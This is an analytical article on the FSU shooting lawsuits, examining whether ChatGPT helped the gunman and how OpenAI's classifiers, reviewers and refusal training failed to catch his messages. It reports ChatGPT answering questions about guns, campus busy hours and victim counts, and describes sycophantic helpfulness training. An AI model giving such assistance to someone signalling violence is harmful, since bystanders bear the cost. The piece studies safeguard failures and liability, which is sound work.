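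Days before the attack, ChatGPT remarked that Ikner had recently become a Christian, which shows that it retained some information from earlier chats. A chatbot might save that kind of personal detail to tailor its replies, but it would have a less obvious reason to save a question about a past shooting. Even if ChatGPT had such a detail, it would have had to treat it as a warning. In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it was still "researching ways to ensure robust behavior across multiple conversations", and gave the example of a user who mentions suicide in one chat and then starts another. This is good evidence that ChatGPT could not reliably carry a warning sign from one chat to the next four months earlier.

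OpenAI admitted in the same post that its safeguards also weaken in long chats, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first, then after many messages give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI did not explain why. One plausible reason is that most training examples are short, so the model has had less training in behaving safely after hundreds of messages.

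Askins quotes this admission against OpenAI, but it is hard to apply to Ikner. He exchanged more than 13,000 messages with ChatGPT in what Joshi describes as hundreds of chats. That is an average of between 13 and 130 messages per chat, and the chats on the last morning could have been much shorter or longer. ChatGPT rarely mentioned a suicide hotline to him, which is consistent with OpenAI's admission, but a model that was inconsistent from the start would have produced the same result.

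### Automated scanning

OpenAI also runs separate programs over its users' conversations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several kinds, including classifiers, reasoning models, hash matching and blocklists. A classifier scores text for signs of a given kind of content, such as violence. If the score passes OpenAI's threshold, the system can block the reply or flag the conversation. A reasoning model can weigh a longer passage in context, but it costs more to run. Hash matching compares files with digital fingerprints of known prohibited material, and blocklists catch specific terms or links. Neither helps much with ordinary questions in a user's own words.

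OpenAI says that these systems analyse what users write and how they behave. It does not say how much of a user's history each tool examines, which matters in Ikner's case. A classifier that scores one message at a time will miss a plan spread over ten. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2026 that a message can seem harmless until it forms part of a pattern.

Classifiers can also misjudge a single message. In August 2025, OpenAI said that some content had got past its filters, usually because a classifier had underestimated its severity, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. OpenAI was writing mainly about users in distress, so it may have been referring more to self-harm than to violence. Lowering a threshold catches more dangerous messages but also flags more harmless messages and users.

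Nobody outside OpenAI has seen how its classifiers scored Ikner's messages. His questions about guns and the student union probably scored low for violence, because gun owners and students often ask such things. His questions about a shooting at FSU mention violence openly and may have scored higher. But a frightened student could have asked the first of these, and a classifier that flagged it would also flag many similar questions.

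### Human review and bans

OpenAI says that when the scans flag a conversation, its reviewers consider the messages around the flagged one and any relevant pattern of behaviour over time. They then decide whether the user has broken the rules or may carry out an act of violence, and dismiss the case, act on it or escalate it for a more detailed investigation. In August 2025 the company described the reviewers of threats to others as "a small team" with the power to ban accounts. In the most serious cases, OpenAI may also tell the police.

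A reviewer who saw Ikner's questions about FSU, media coverage and guns together would have had a far better chance of recognising the danger than a classifier processing them one at a time. But reviewers depend on the scans to flag conversations, and they can misjudge a case or reach it too late. Ikner asked about a shooting at FSU some time before 9:27 and opened fire at 11:57. If that question was the first to be flagged, a reviewer had about two and a half hours to read it and act. OpenAI gives no typical review time in either of its descriptions.

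A ban removes the user's access. OpenAI says it also bans the user's other accounts, tries to stop them from opening new ones, and allows appeals. Banning Ikner weeks before the attack would have cut him off from ChatGPT's later answers, unless he found a way back in. He had received all of those answers by 11:55, so a ban then would have changed nothing.

Ikner's chats included graphic sexual descriptions of a minor, according to Orlando Weekly. OpenAI forbids such content, and it should be much easier for a classifier to detect than a plan for an attack. Yet he was still using ChatGPT on 17 April. Unless the messages were less explicit than that summary implies, the scans probably missed them or staff did not act on a flag.

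### Why ChatGPT answered

OpenAI has not published an explanation of how its safeguards handled Ikner's messages. There are several candidates, and more than one may be true.

| Possible explanation | What is documented | What is inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Each question looked harmless | Refusal training relied on the intent that the wording suggested | That the model treated Ikner's questions this way |
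| Context did not carry over between chats | OpenAI was still working on this problem in August 2025 | That his practical questions were in a different chat from those about shootings |
| Safeguards weakened in a long chat | OpenAI admitted that this can happen | That any chat that morning was long enough |
| Training rewarded helpfulness | OpenAI trains on users' approval, and ChatGPT kept offering Ikner more help | That this made the model more willing to answer |
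| The scans raised no flag | Nothing | Both lawsuits allege it, and OpenAI's statements are consistent with it |
| The scans raised a flag, but nobody acted in time | Nothing | Possible, with no direct evidence |

Lost context cannot explain all the answers. The question about a number of victims at FSU was almost certainly in the same chat as the question before it, so ChatGPT had access to both. The most likely explanation is that the model treated the exchange as a conversation about the news. Its reply is consistent with this, since it discussed how the press had covered the 2014 shooting on the campus.

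ChatGPT's answers to the questions about guns and the student union are harder to explain without knowing where each chat began. If Ikner asked the questions in a new chat, their harmless wording is enough to explain why the model answered. If he asked them in the chat where he had just raised a shooting at FSU, the model had probably been trained in a way that made it give too much weight to the latest request and too little to earlier messages.

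ChatGPT included some safety advice in its answers about guns. It warned that the wrong ammunition could injure the person firing and, according to Joshi, gave standard safe-handling advice about the handgun. A new gun owner needs this advice, which suggests that the model was treating Ikner as one. The published advice addresses accidental injury to the user but not the danger he might pose to other people.

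The helpfulness explanation is that ChatGPT answered because OpenAI trains its models to please users. People rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. Askins argues that raters prefer agreeable replies, so the model learns to be agreeable. After the failed GPT-4o update, OpenAI confirmed that it uses signals such as the thumbs-up button and that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. This training probably explains why ChatGPT tends to end its replies by offering more help. It explains the answers themselves less well, because a model that wasn't trained to please users could still tell a student when the union is busy if nothing marked the question as dangerous.

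OpenAI's public defence is closest to the idea that each question looked harmless on its own. In PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, a company spokesman describes the answers as factual responses that did not encourage illegal or harmful activity. This addresses the content of each answer, but not whether the model should have connected the questions.

Much less is known about the scans and the reviewers. OpenAI told the Florida Phoenix that it identified the account "after learning of the incident in late April 2025", and FOX 35's *ChatGPT lawsuit* includes a similar statement without the date. This suggests that staff looked for the account only after the attack, but it doesn't rule out an earlier alert that nobody read or that a reviewer dismissed. The Phoenix asked how OpenAI's reporting system worked and got no answer.

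OpenAI has argued in court that it "could not have known what the shooter planned", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That could be true even if an automated system had flagged a violent message earlier, because the alert would not necessarily have revealed a plan.

Joshi and Askins both allege that ChatGPT failed to flag Ikner's conversations for human review. The chat logs they quote cannot prove this, because an internal alert would not appear in the text of a chat. OpenAI's own records should show whether there was an alert, but the company has not said.

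## The case that ChatGPT helped to plan the attack

Florida's attorney general and the victims who have sued OpenAI argue that ChatGPT helped Ikner to plan the attack. Their case does not depend on any one answer. What matters to them is that a single product received all of his messages and kept helping him. The argument has five premises:

1. Taken together, Ikner's messages showed that he was planning an attack.
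2. ChatGPT gave him details that he could use.
3. ChatGPT kept him engaged, and nothing interrupted the conversation.
4. OpenAI could have built a safer product.
5. OpenAI could foresee that someone would use ChatGPT in this way.

The civil lawsuits all depend on some version of this argument. For a criminal conviction, prosecutors would also have to prove intent.

### A plan spread across many messages

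Joshi argues that the conversations, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to conclude that Ikner was about to hurt people. By the last morning, Ikner had told ChatGPT that he was lonely, had been bullied and kept being rejected when he tried to date. He had also uploaded photographs of guns and discussed several school shootings. According to Joshi, ChatGPT had helped him decide to go to FSU, and later chats showed that he was a student there. So when he asked about a shooting at FSU, he had already revealed a grievance, access to weapons and a connection to the university.

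Askins thinks ChatGPT should have made a less obvious connection between Ikner's earlier questions about whether a suicide would make the news and an interest in notoriety. Those questions do resemble his later one about how many victims it takes to get into the media.

Both plaintiffs chose these exchanges in hindsight from more than 13,000 messages. The "thinking human" would have needed the whole record and a reason to read it, and no public evidence shows that anyone at OpenAI looked at it before the attack. The messages from the morning of the attack are much stronger evidence for the plaintiffs than those from the year before. Within about three hours, Ikner asked about a shooting at his own university, the number of victims, two guns and the busiest time at a campus building.

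Joshi can make this argument without knowing how OpenAI's systems worked. She alleges that ChatGPT either failed to connect the messages or was never able to, and she regards both as defects.

### Usable details and constant engagement

The plaintiffs' best evidence of practical help is that ChatGPT explained how to use the kind of handgun the gunman used to kill two people, and that it named a busy period at the student union that included the time of the attack. Both lawsuits also stress its instructions about the shotgun, but the shotgun did not fire, so those instructions probably contributed little to anyone's injuries.

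Askins claims that Ikner "would have been unable to carry out" the attack without ChatGPT. This is hard to believe, because he was a student who knew the campus and had access to two guns. But she may not need to prove it. Joshi claims only that OpenAI's failures were a "substantial factor" in the harm, which allows for other causes.

The alleged answers about suppressors, ammunition and the lethality of wounds could be even more damaging, but neither complaint quotes them, so a jury would need to see the transcripts.

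Joshi argues that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking when it should "refuse, interrupt, or reality-test". She says it flattered Ikner, bonded with him over characters in shooting games and gained his trust. In its civil complaint, the Florida Attorney General's Office suggests that OpenAI had a commercial motive, because longer conversations give it more training data and draw users towards paid subscriptions. The office cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". That ratio is weak evidence by itself, because "yes" is the right answer to many harmless questions.

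Joshi also makes the more serious allegation that ChatGPT encouraged Ikner's delusions and helped to convince him that bringing about change can require violence. If so, it did much more than answer questions. But neither she nor Askins quotes any message in which ChatGPT endorses violence or Ikner expresses a delusion. In part of her complaint, Joshi warns of users who become fixated on "identifiable individuals", which sounds more like a stalking case. Her lawyers may have adapted that passage from another lawsuit.

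The claim that nothing interrupted Ikner is easier to support. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a counsellor or a crisis line, but he still had full access three minutes before the first shot. In all the published reports, no one at OpenAI paused a chat, restricted his account or contacted him.

### The safeguards the plaintiffs say were missing

Askins lists sixteen safety measures that she says were available, and Joshi gives a similar list. OpenAI already used some of them in some form, such as scanning replies, training models on human feedback and sending flagged conversations to reviewers. The plaintiffs' complaint about these measures is really that OpenAI carried them out badly.

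The proposal that best fits the case is to detect risk across conversations. Joshi describes a memory system that would index each user's subjects, behaviour and mood to recognise dangerous patterns. OpenAI had already built a memory feature to personalise ChatGPT's answers, so the plaintiffs can fairly ask why it developed memory for convenience before safety. The drawback is that the system would keep a running record of every user's moods and interests, though nearly all users are harmless.

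Joshi also proposes human checkpoints. When a conversation suggested possible harm to others, the system would transfer it to a moderator, who could decide whether to involve the police. On 17 April a moderator would have had only a couple of hours to act.

Neither plaintiff offers a test showing that such a system would have picked out Ikner. In the electronic copy of Joshi's complaint, the links in her list of safeguards lead to Google searches for terms such as "prompt shields" and "intent classification", not to engineering studies. Plaintiffs normally bring expert evidence later in a case, so its absence doesn't defeat their claims at this stage. But for now, they only assert that these measures "could have reduced or prevented" the harm, as Askins puts it.

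OpenAI's later changes give the plaintiffs some support. In October 2026 the company said ChatGPT would be able to end chats with people who seemed to be fixating on violence, so it evidently thinks this is practical now. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use later improvements to prove that a product was defective, but they may admit them as evidence that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that.

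### What OpenAI could foresee

OpenAI's own documents are good evidence that it foresaw this kind of harm. The Florida Attorney General's Office quotes a 2023 technical report in which OpenAI warned that GPT-4 might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Two months before the shooting, OpenAI wrote in the Model Spec that a model might help a user to carry out a violent act. The state concludes that OpenAI knew of the danger and ignored it. The documents are much better evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger than that it ignored it, since a company that discloses a risk may also be working to reduce it.

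For the second half, the state relies on the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. It alleges that OpenAI moved the launch up to the day before a rival announcement by Google and cut months of safety testing to one week. It also alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. One employee said the company had "planned the launch after-party prior to knowing if it was safe to launch".

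This matters because Ikner was probably using GPT-4o. The state names five people who used that model "to devastating effect" but does not include him, so it may not be sure which model he used. GPT-4o also launched eleven months before the attack. What OpenAI learned about the model's weaknesses in those months would be more relevant than its initial testing, but the plaintiffs say less about what it learned.

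The state also lists other violent acts that it links to ChatGPT:

- an explosion outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, after a man asked about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks
- the killing of an 83-year-old woman by her son, after ChatGPT had supported his suspicions about her
- a man's killing of his wife in Maine, after he had spent hours a day with ChatGPT and come to believe that robots were taking over
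- the attack at Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia
- the deaths of two graduate students at the University of South Florida, where the suspect allegedly asked about disposing of bodies.

Only one of these cases, the Las Vegas explosion on 1 January 2025, happened before the FSU shooting, which weakens them as evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. The explosion still helps the plaintiffs, because police announced within days that the man had used ChatGPT, and he too had asked factual questions. OpenAI therefore had more than three months' notice that someone could prepare an attack in this way. The later cases are relevant to whether ChatGPT is dangerous now, which matters for the state's request for court orders but not for what OpenAI should have known in April 2025.

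Askins's most striking allegation has a similar problem. She says that in the summer of 2025, OpenAI staff discussed about ten cases in which users had talked to ChatGPT about mass shootings or extreme violence, and that senior leaders decided not to report most of them to the authorities, including the case of the person later accused of the Tumbler Ridge attack. Askins acknowledges that this happened after she was shot, but offers it as evidence of the company's attitude. It may be more useful to her as evidence about safeguards. If OpenAI could find such users that summer, she can ask why it had not found Ikner a few months earlier.

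The state also cites a test by Mark Follman, a journalist at Mother Jones, who posed as someone planning a mass shooting. He reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT had recommended a particular rifle after he referred to school shootings. A gun recommendation in that context is worse than anything in the published parts of Ikner's chats. The test suggests that OpenAI had not fixed the problem a year later, but it cannot show how the 2025 version would have answered.

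### The civil claims

| | Joshi | Askins | State of Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 10 May 2026, federal court | 14 July 2026, federal court | 1 June 2026, state court |
| Defendants | OpenAI companies and Ikner | OpenAI companies and Altman | OpenAI companies and Altman |
| Main claims against OpenAI | Negligence, defective design, failure to warn, negligent entrustment, wrongful death | Negligent and defective design, failure to warn, negligent entrustment, negligent undertaking, aiding and abetting | Unfair and deceptive trade practices, negligence, defective design, failure to warn, misrepresentation, public nuisance |
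| What the plaintiff wants | Compensation and punitive damages | Compensation and punitive damages | Damages, civil penalties and court orders |

To prove negligence, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI owed the victims a duty of care, and that it breached that duty and so contributed to their injuries. Joshi bases the duty partly on OpenAI's stated mission to benefit "all of humanity", which she treats as a voluntary promise to protect the public. Courts may be reluctant to base a legal duty on such a broad statement.

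Askins makes a more specific argument, which she calls negligent undertaking. She argues that because OpenAI chose to monitor its users' conversations and refer some of them to the police, it had to do so with reasonable care. This bases the duty on something OpenAI did, but it could have a perverse effect, because a company that never looked at its users' conversations might escape the duty.

Under strict product liability, the plaintiffs have to prove that ChatGPT is a product and that a defect in it caused the harm, but not that OpenAI was careless. Joshi says ChatGPT's design is defective by both of the usual tests, because it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and its risks outweigh its benefits. To show that it is a product, she stresses that OpenAI markets it to the public and supplies every user with the same uncustomised copy. That last point seems to conflict with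 her complaint that ChatGPT tailored itself to Ikner, though identical software can give different answers to different people.

The claims about warnings look weaker. The people on campus were not using ChatGPT, and a notice that it could assist violent people would hardly have deterred Ikner. Joshi replies that warnings would have helped users, bystanders, the police and OpenAI to notice dangerous behaviour earlier, but she does not say who would have noticed Ikner's.

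Negligent entrustment is the legal idea behind suing someone for lending a car to a driver they know is dangerous. Joshi and Askins say OpenAI should have cut off Ikner's access because it knew or should have known he was dangerous. This claim depends heavily on the first premise, that the danger was visible in his messages.

Both women also expect OpenAI to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. They argue that the law does not apply because ChatGPT writes its own replies.

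Florida's lawsuit is much broader. The state mainly accuses OpenAI of knowingly releasing and aggressively marketing ChatGPT while hiding serious risks, according to the Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. It objects to OpenAI's advertising, its collection of children's data and ChatGPT's effects on learning and mental health. It wants damages, plus penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation of its consumer law.

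Only a handful of the 309 paragraphs in the state's complaint concern the FSU shooting. The state cites Joshi's complaint for most of the details, even though its own prosecutors have reviewed the chat logs. Its account therefore does little to confirm hers. Florida could also win on its other claims, such as those about children's data, without the court deciding whether ChatGPT helped Ikner.

### Florida's law on principals

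The criminal investigation relies on a different law, section 777.011 of the Florida Statutes. Under it, anyone who "aids, abets, counsels, hires, or otherwise procures" a crime is a principal to that crime if someone commits or attempts it. Principals face the same punishment as the person who carried out the crime, even if they were not there. The Florida Attorney General's Office cited this rule when it announced the investigation.

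Under Florida's standard jury instruction, someone who helped with a crime can be convicted only if they had a "conscious intent" that the crime take place. They must also have done or said something that was meant to encourage, assist or advise the person who committed the crime, and that did so. ChatGPT's answers may well have assisted Ikner, so intent is the harder requirement to prove.

Uthmeier's remark that ChatGPT would face murder charges if it were a person does not address this difficulty. A shop assistant who explains a shotgun to a customer is not guilty of murder if the customer later shoots someone. Uthmeier's comparison still has some force, because juries usually have to infer intent from what people do. If a friend had heard Ikner ask how many victims at FSU would make the news, and had then explained his guns and told him when the union was busy, a prosecutor could ask a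 jury to infer that the friend wanted to help.

The law does not treat ChatGPT as a person, though, and nobody has shown that it had any intent. Prosecutors would have to show intent on OpenAI's part, which a company can form only through the people who act for it. Perry (2026) reports in *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* that the attorney general is looking for it in executives' design choices and in what they knew. His request for lists of OpenAI's managers and ChatGPT staff fits that approach.

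| Where the intent might come from | What prosecutors would have to show | Public evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| An employee who saw the chats | That someone understood the plan and wanted ChatGPT to help with it | None |
| Executives' design choices | That a leader intended ChatGPT to assist such crimes | Claims of rushed testing and weakened refusals, which suggest carelessness or recklessness |
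| Wilful blindness | That someone strongly suspected the plan and deliberately avoided confirming it | Askins alleges this in her civil case but identifies no such person |
| The combined knowledge of several employees | That together they knew enough to recognise the plan | None |

A further weakness of the last two routes is that they help to prove knowledge rather than intent. Courts sometimes treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge, and some federal courts have added together what different employees knew. But Florida's jury instruction requires a conscious intent that the crime happen, and an executive can know that a product is risky while hoping that nobody misuses it.

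The United States Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) adds to the doubts. Relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Facebook and Google had aided the group by letting it use their platforms. The court unanimously rejected the claim, reasoning that the companies had known the group was among their users but had not consciously taken part in the attack. The case concerned a federal civil law, so it does not bind a Florida court in a murder prosecution. It is still an unhelpful precedent for anyone arguing that a company is complicit because it knows in general that its product is misused.

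Florida could reply that the platforms in that case carried other people's posts, whereas ChatGPT wrote individual answers for the accused. The relatives also could not connect the platforms closely to the particular attack, whereas ChatGPT discussed the building where the Florida State shooting took place. These differences help to show that ChatGPT gave assistance, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant it to.

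Askins makes the same accusation in a civil suit. She alleges that OpenAI had "actual knowledge" of Ikner's intention because it was in his messages, or was wilfully blind to it. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal case, but she still has to persuade a court that a company knows whatever its users type, even if no employee has read it, which would mean that OpenAI knows the contents of billions of private conversations.

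### The proposed criminal penalties

On 8 September 2026, Uthmeier proposed a law that would make a company liable if an AI product it owned, controlled or only distributed took part in a crime, according to CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies*. This would include companies with "practical control" over a system's design, training, deployment or safety settings. WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026) lists the penalties as heavy fines, payments to victims, a court-appointed monitor and suspension of business in Florida.

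These penalties would give Florida a way to punish a company. The punishment for first-degree murder in the state is death or life imprisonment, and, as Uthmeier remarked, the state cannot imprison a company.

It is unclear whether the proposal would also remove the problem of intent. The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) notes that Uthmeier's office did not release the full wording. If a company were liable whenever its chatbot "participated" in a crime, prosecutors might not have to prove what anyone at the company intended. The law would need to define participation carefully, or a company could be liable because its chatbot gave a burglar directions to a street.

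Uthmeier described a larger role for AI than that. "It answers the questions, picks the hour, chooses the place," he said in a statement quoted in MLex's *Tech companies should be liable for chatbot-assisted crimes, Florida AG says* (2026). The published chats do not fully match that description, since Ikner named the place himself.

Even if Florida passes the law, prosecutors will not be able to apply it to the FSU shooting. The US Constitution bars states from punishing conduct under a criminal law passed afterward, so any charge would have to rest on the law as it stood in April 2025.

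## The case that ChatGPT gave ordinary factual answers

In response to the plaintiffs, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave Ikner facts anyone could have found. *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting* (Martin, 2026) reports that after Joshi sued in May 2026, company spokesman Drew Pusateri said the information "could be found broadly across public sources on the internet". OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT encouraged the attack, and says it could not have known the plan. If all of this is right, ChatGPT was about as responsible for the shooting as a public library would have been for providing the same facts.

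### The argument for OpenAI

Elizabeth Nolan Brown, a writer at the libertarian magazine Reason, makes the fullest public case for this view in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting*. She objects to the word "advised" because, she argues, ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously come from a would-be murderer. People ask how guns work because they are curious, hunt or want to protect themselves. Academics, media critics and campaigners against gun violence study what prominent shootings have in common. Someone afraid of school shootings might well ask what would happen after one at FSU.

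Brown also doubts that the older messages contained warning signs. She argues that most people who contemplate suicide never shoot anyone, and that it is natural to want information about attempts to assassinate a president. She adds that Ikner may have asked his more worrying questions in separate sessions, and that nothing shows ChatGPT remembered one when he asked the next.

Brown also thinks it "silly" to imagine that Ikner could not have carried out the attack without ChatGPT's answers, since a basic internet search would have supplied the same information. She argues that a chatbot that refused to discuss guns or past shootings would let down people with good reasons to ask, and a determined criminal would look elsewhere. She expects companies that fear being sued to report large numbers of innocent users to the police.

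This argument is persuasive for most of the questions on their own. But Brown doesn't discuss the worst exchange, about whether a particular number of victims at FSU would be enough. A harmless purpose is possible here too (the user might have been comparing a hypothetical attack with the one in 2014), but it is much harder to imagine.

Her comparison with earlier panics, when people blamed violent films and video games for crimes, is also a poor fit. Critics of video games claimed that the games made players violent, whereas the plaintiffs' best-documented complaint is that ChatGPT gave practical information to someone who may already have decided on violence. The comparison works better against Joshi's allegation that ChatGPT fed Ikner's delusions.

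OpenAI's word "factual" is a little generous. It suits an explanation of a safety mechanism better than a forecast of how the country would react to a shooting that had not happened, or a judgement that a certain number of victims would be enough. ChatGPT based the forecast and the judgement on facts about past shootings, but Ikner could not have looked up either answer.

### What the answers added

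Whether the answers added anything depends on where else Ikner could have got them and how much trouble it would have been.

| Kind of answer | Where else he could have got it | What ChatGPT probably added |
|---|---|---|
| What the guns in his photographs were | The markings on the guns, or an image search | Very little |
| How to operate the guns | The makers' manuals, online videos, or someone at home | Speed, and a chance to ask follow-up questions |
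| Whether ammunition suited a gun | The manual, the packaging or a gun shop | Speed, and a safety warning |
| When the student union was busy | His own experience, other students, or a map service that shows busy hours | Confirmation |
| What happens to school shooters | News reports and court records | A summary |
| How the media cover shootings | News archives and academic research | A short answer drawn from scattered material |
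| How the country would react to a shooting at FSU | Reports of earlier shootings, with some guesswork | A forecast for his own campus |
| Whether a number of victims at FSU would be enough | No obvious source | A direct answer to his own question |

OpenAI is nearly right about guns. Manufacturers publish their manuals for free, and a person with the gun in front of them could learn the basics in ten minutes without a chatbot.

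The student union's busy hours were even easier to find. Google Maps has shown typical busy hours for many public places since long before ChatGPT existed, and anyone who had bought lunch on campus would have a fair idea of when the union was crowded. Ikner's question suggests that he wasn't sure or wanted to check, so ChatGPT's answer may have affected when the attack took place, but he could have got the same answer in many other ways.

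A search would have been a weaker substitute for ChatGPT's answers on media coverage than for its other answers. Criminologists have studied why some mass shootings get more coverage than others, but a reader would have to find their papers and apply the findings to a particular university. ChatGPT did that for Ikner in about a minute. The answer may not have helped him, though. If he already believed that a shooting would make him notorious, it added little to what he thought he knew.

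ChatGPT's answers about suppressors and the lethality of wounds have not been quoted, so they cannot be compared with the information on a gun forum or in a medical textbook. If they were specific, they would be the biggest exception to OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT added nothing.

The fact that the information was available elsewhere is a much stronger defence in the civil cases than against the criminal theory. The civil plaintiffs have to show that OpenAI's conduct contributed to the deaths and injuries, and a jury could decide that the answers made no difference. In criminal law, a person who drives a robber to the bank is an accomplice even if the robber could have taken the bus. Prosecutors would likewise have to show that the answers assisted the attack, but not that it was impossible without them.

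OpenAI's test of "meaningful facilitation", which it adopted after the attack, is also stricter than its public defence. Providing information that is available elsewhere can still make a harmful act materially easier, because the person doesn't have to spend time and effort finding it.

### The guns from home and the shotgun that failed

Getting a gun was probably the biggest practical obstacle to the attack, and nothing published suggests that ChatGPT helped Ikner get one. Florida has barred people under 21 from buying guns since 2018, but Ikner, who was 20, had access to his stepmother's.

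Ikner may also have had some experience with firearms. On the day of the attack, the Leon County sheriff, Walter McNeil, said Ikner had taken part in several of his office's training programmes and that it was no surprise he had access to weapons. McNeil did not say whether the programmes included shooting.

No public account explains why the shotgun failed to fire minutes after ChatGPT had described the gun's safety mechanism. The gunman may have misunderstood or ignored the answer, the answer may have been wrong for that gun, or the gun may have had an unrelated fault.

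The failure weakens the link between that answer and the injuries, but it also gives the plaintiffs an argument. A gunman who could not get a shotgun to fire probably had little practice with guns, so he is more likely to have needed ChatGPT's explanation of the handgun. However, Ikner had all morning to find another explanation, and a handgun manual is not hard to find. It is therefore more plausible that ChatGPT saved him some time and perhaps some mistakes than that, as Askins claims, he could not have attacked without it.

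### How a chatbot differs from a search engine

The plaintiffs can accept that the facts were public and still argue that a chatbot delivers them in a more dangerous way. A traditional search engine returns a list of pages that the user must read and compare. ChatGPT combined the material into one answer to the question Ikner asked, and it tailored some answers to his photographs of the guns.

ChatGPT remembered a few personal details, tried to console him when he was in despair, and kept offering to say more. Search engines also suggest related searches, but they don't usually respond to a person's loneliness and then answer his questions about a massacre in the same conversation.

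How much this mattered depends on Ikner's state of mind. If he had already decided to attack, a tailored answer was a convenience. If he was still wavering, a calm, cooperative reply to a question about victims might have made the idea seem more normal, while silence or a question expressing concern might have made him hesitate. There is no direct evidence for either possibility. In the published messages, he never says that ChatGPT changed his mind or strengthened his resolve.

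OpenAI's comparison of ChatGPT with public sources holds for the facts about guns, but ChatGPT seems to have done less than a search engine would have for a suicidal user. Google displays a crisis line above the results of many searches about suicide, while ChatGPT rarely showed Ikner one. A search page might have been safer for such a user.

The difference between ChatGPT and a search engine was already shrinking by April 2025. Google had been putting AI-written summaries above many of its search results for almost a year, so users could get composed answers there too. ChatGPT was also probably searching the web on the morning of the shooting. The remaining differences are the length of the conversation and its personal tone, and the plaintiffs' argument is strongest where it relies on these.

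### The motions to dismiss

OpenAI is now making its argument in court. In September 2026, it asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a lawsuit by a woman who says ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. Law360 reports that the company denied having any duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. In October, Joshi told the court that OpenAI "can't hide behind the First Amendment", as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* put it.

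OpenAI also asked the court that month to dismiss three lawsuits over the shooting, presumably including those of Joshi and Askins. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, the company argued that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one. The court does not appear to have ruled on any of these requests.

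A motion to dismiss comes before the two sides exchange evidence. The judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would support a valid legal claim. "We could not have known" is therefore a difficult argument for OpenAI to make at this stage, because the plaintiffs allege that the danger was visible in the messages. OpenAI has to persuade the judge that this allegation is implausible even on the plaintiffs' own account, or that the company would owe the victims nothing even if it were true. If the motions fail, the plaintiffs can ask for OpenAI's internal records, including any alerts on Ikner's account. Otherwise, those records may never become public through these cases.

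The argument that ChatGPT is not a product has some support in older cases about books. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after using a mushroom encyclopedia to decide which mushrooms to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas and information in the book were not a product, so strict product liability did not apply. But the court contrasted the book with aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. It suggested that software might be closer to the charts. ChatGPT is software that produces information, so each side can cite the decision.

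Congress could settle the question. In 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. However, a new law might not cover an earlier attack.

The only related ruling so far, in Florida's own civil lawsuit, concerns which court should hear the case. A federal judge in Fort Pierce sent it back to state court in September 2026 (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). State and federal judges may therefore reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

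### The First Amendment

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech from the government. It can also limit private lawsuits, because a court that orders someone to pay damages for speech is using government power. In its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, treats such lawsuits as a threat to free expression.

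Joshi's reply strongly suggests that OpenAI has invoked the First Amendment against her. The Supreme Court said in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) that creating and spreading information is speech, and the First Amendment protects a reference book that explains how a handgun works. OpenAI can argue that the same explanation is still protected when a computer writes it.

FIRE filed its brief in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the closest precedent. Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company behind Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, after her teenage son killed himself. The company moved to dismiss the case in January 2025. It argued that her claims would punish expressive content and violate millions of users' rights to engage in and receive protected speech, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

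The company relied on earlier cases in which families had blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on the game Dungeons & Dragons. Courthouse News reports that the company's lawyer wrote that "the medium makes no difference". The company also compared its chatbots to video game characters, which courts have protected.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the claims on free-speech grounds, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She agreed that the company could assert its users' First Amendment rights, but she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech" (quoted in Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces wrongful death suit over teen's suicide after ChatGPT conversations*). She also allowed Garcia's product claims to proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app rather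 than the ideas expressed in it.

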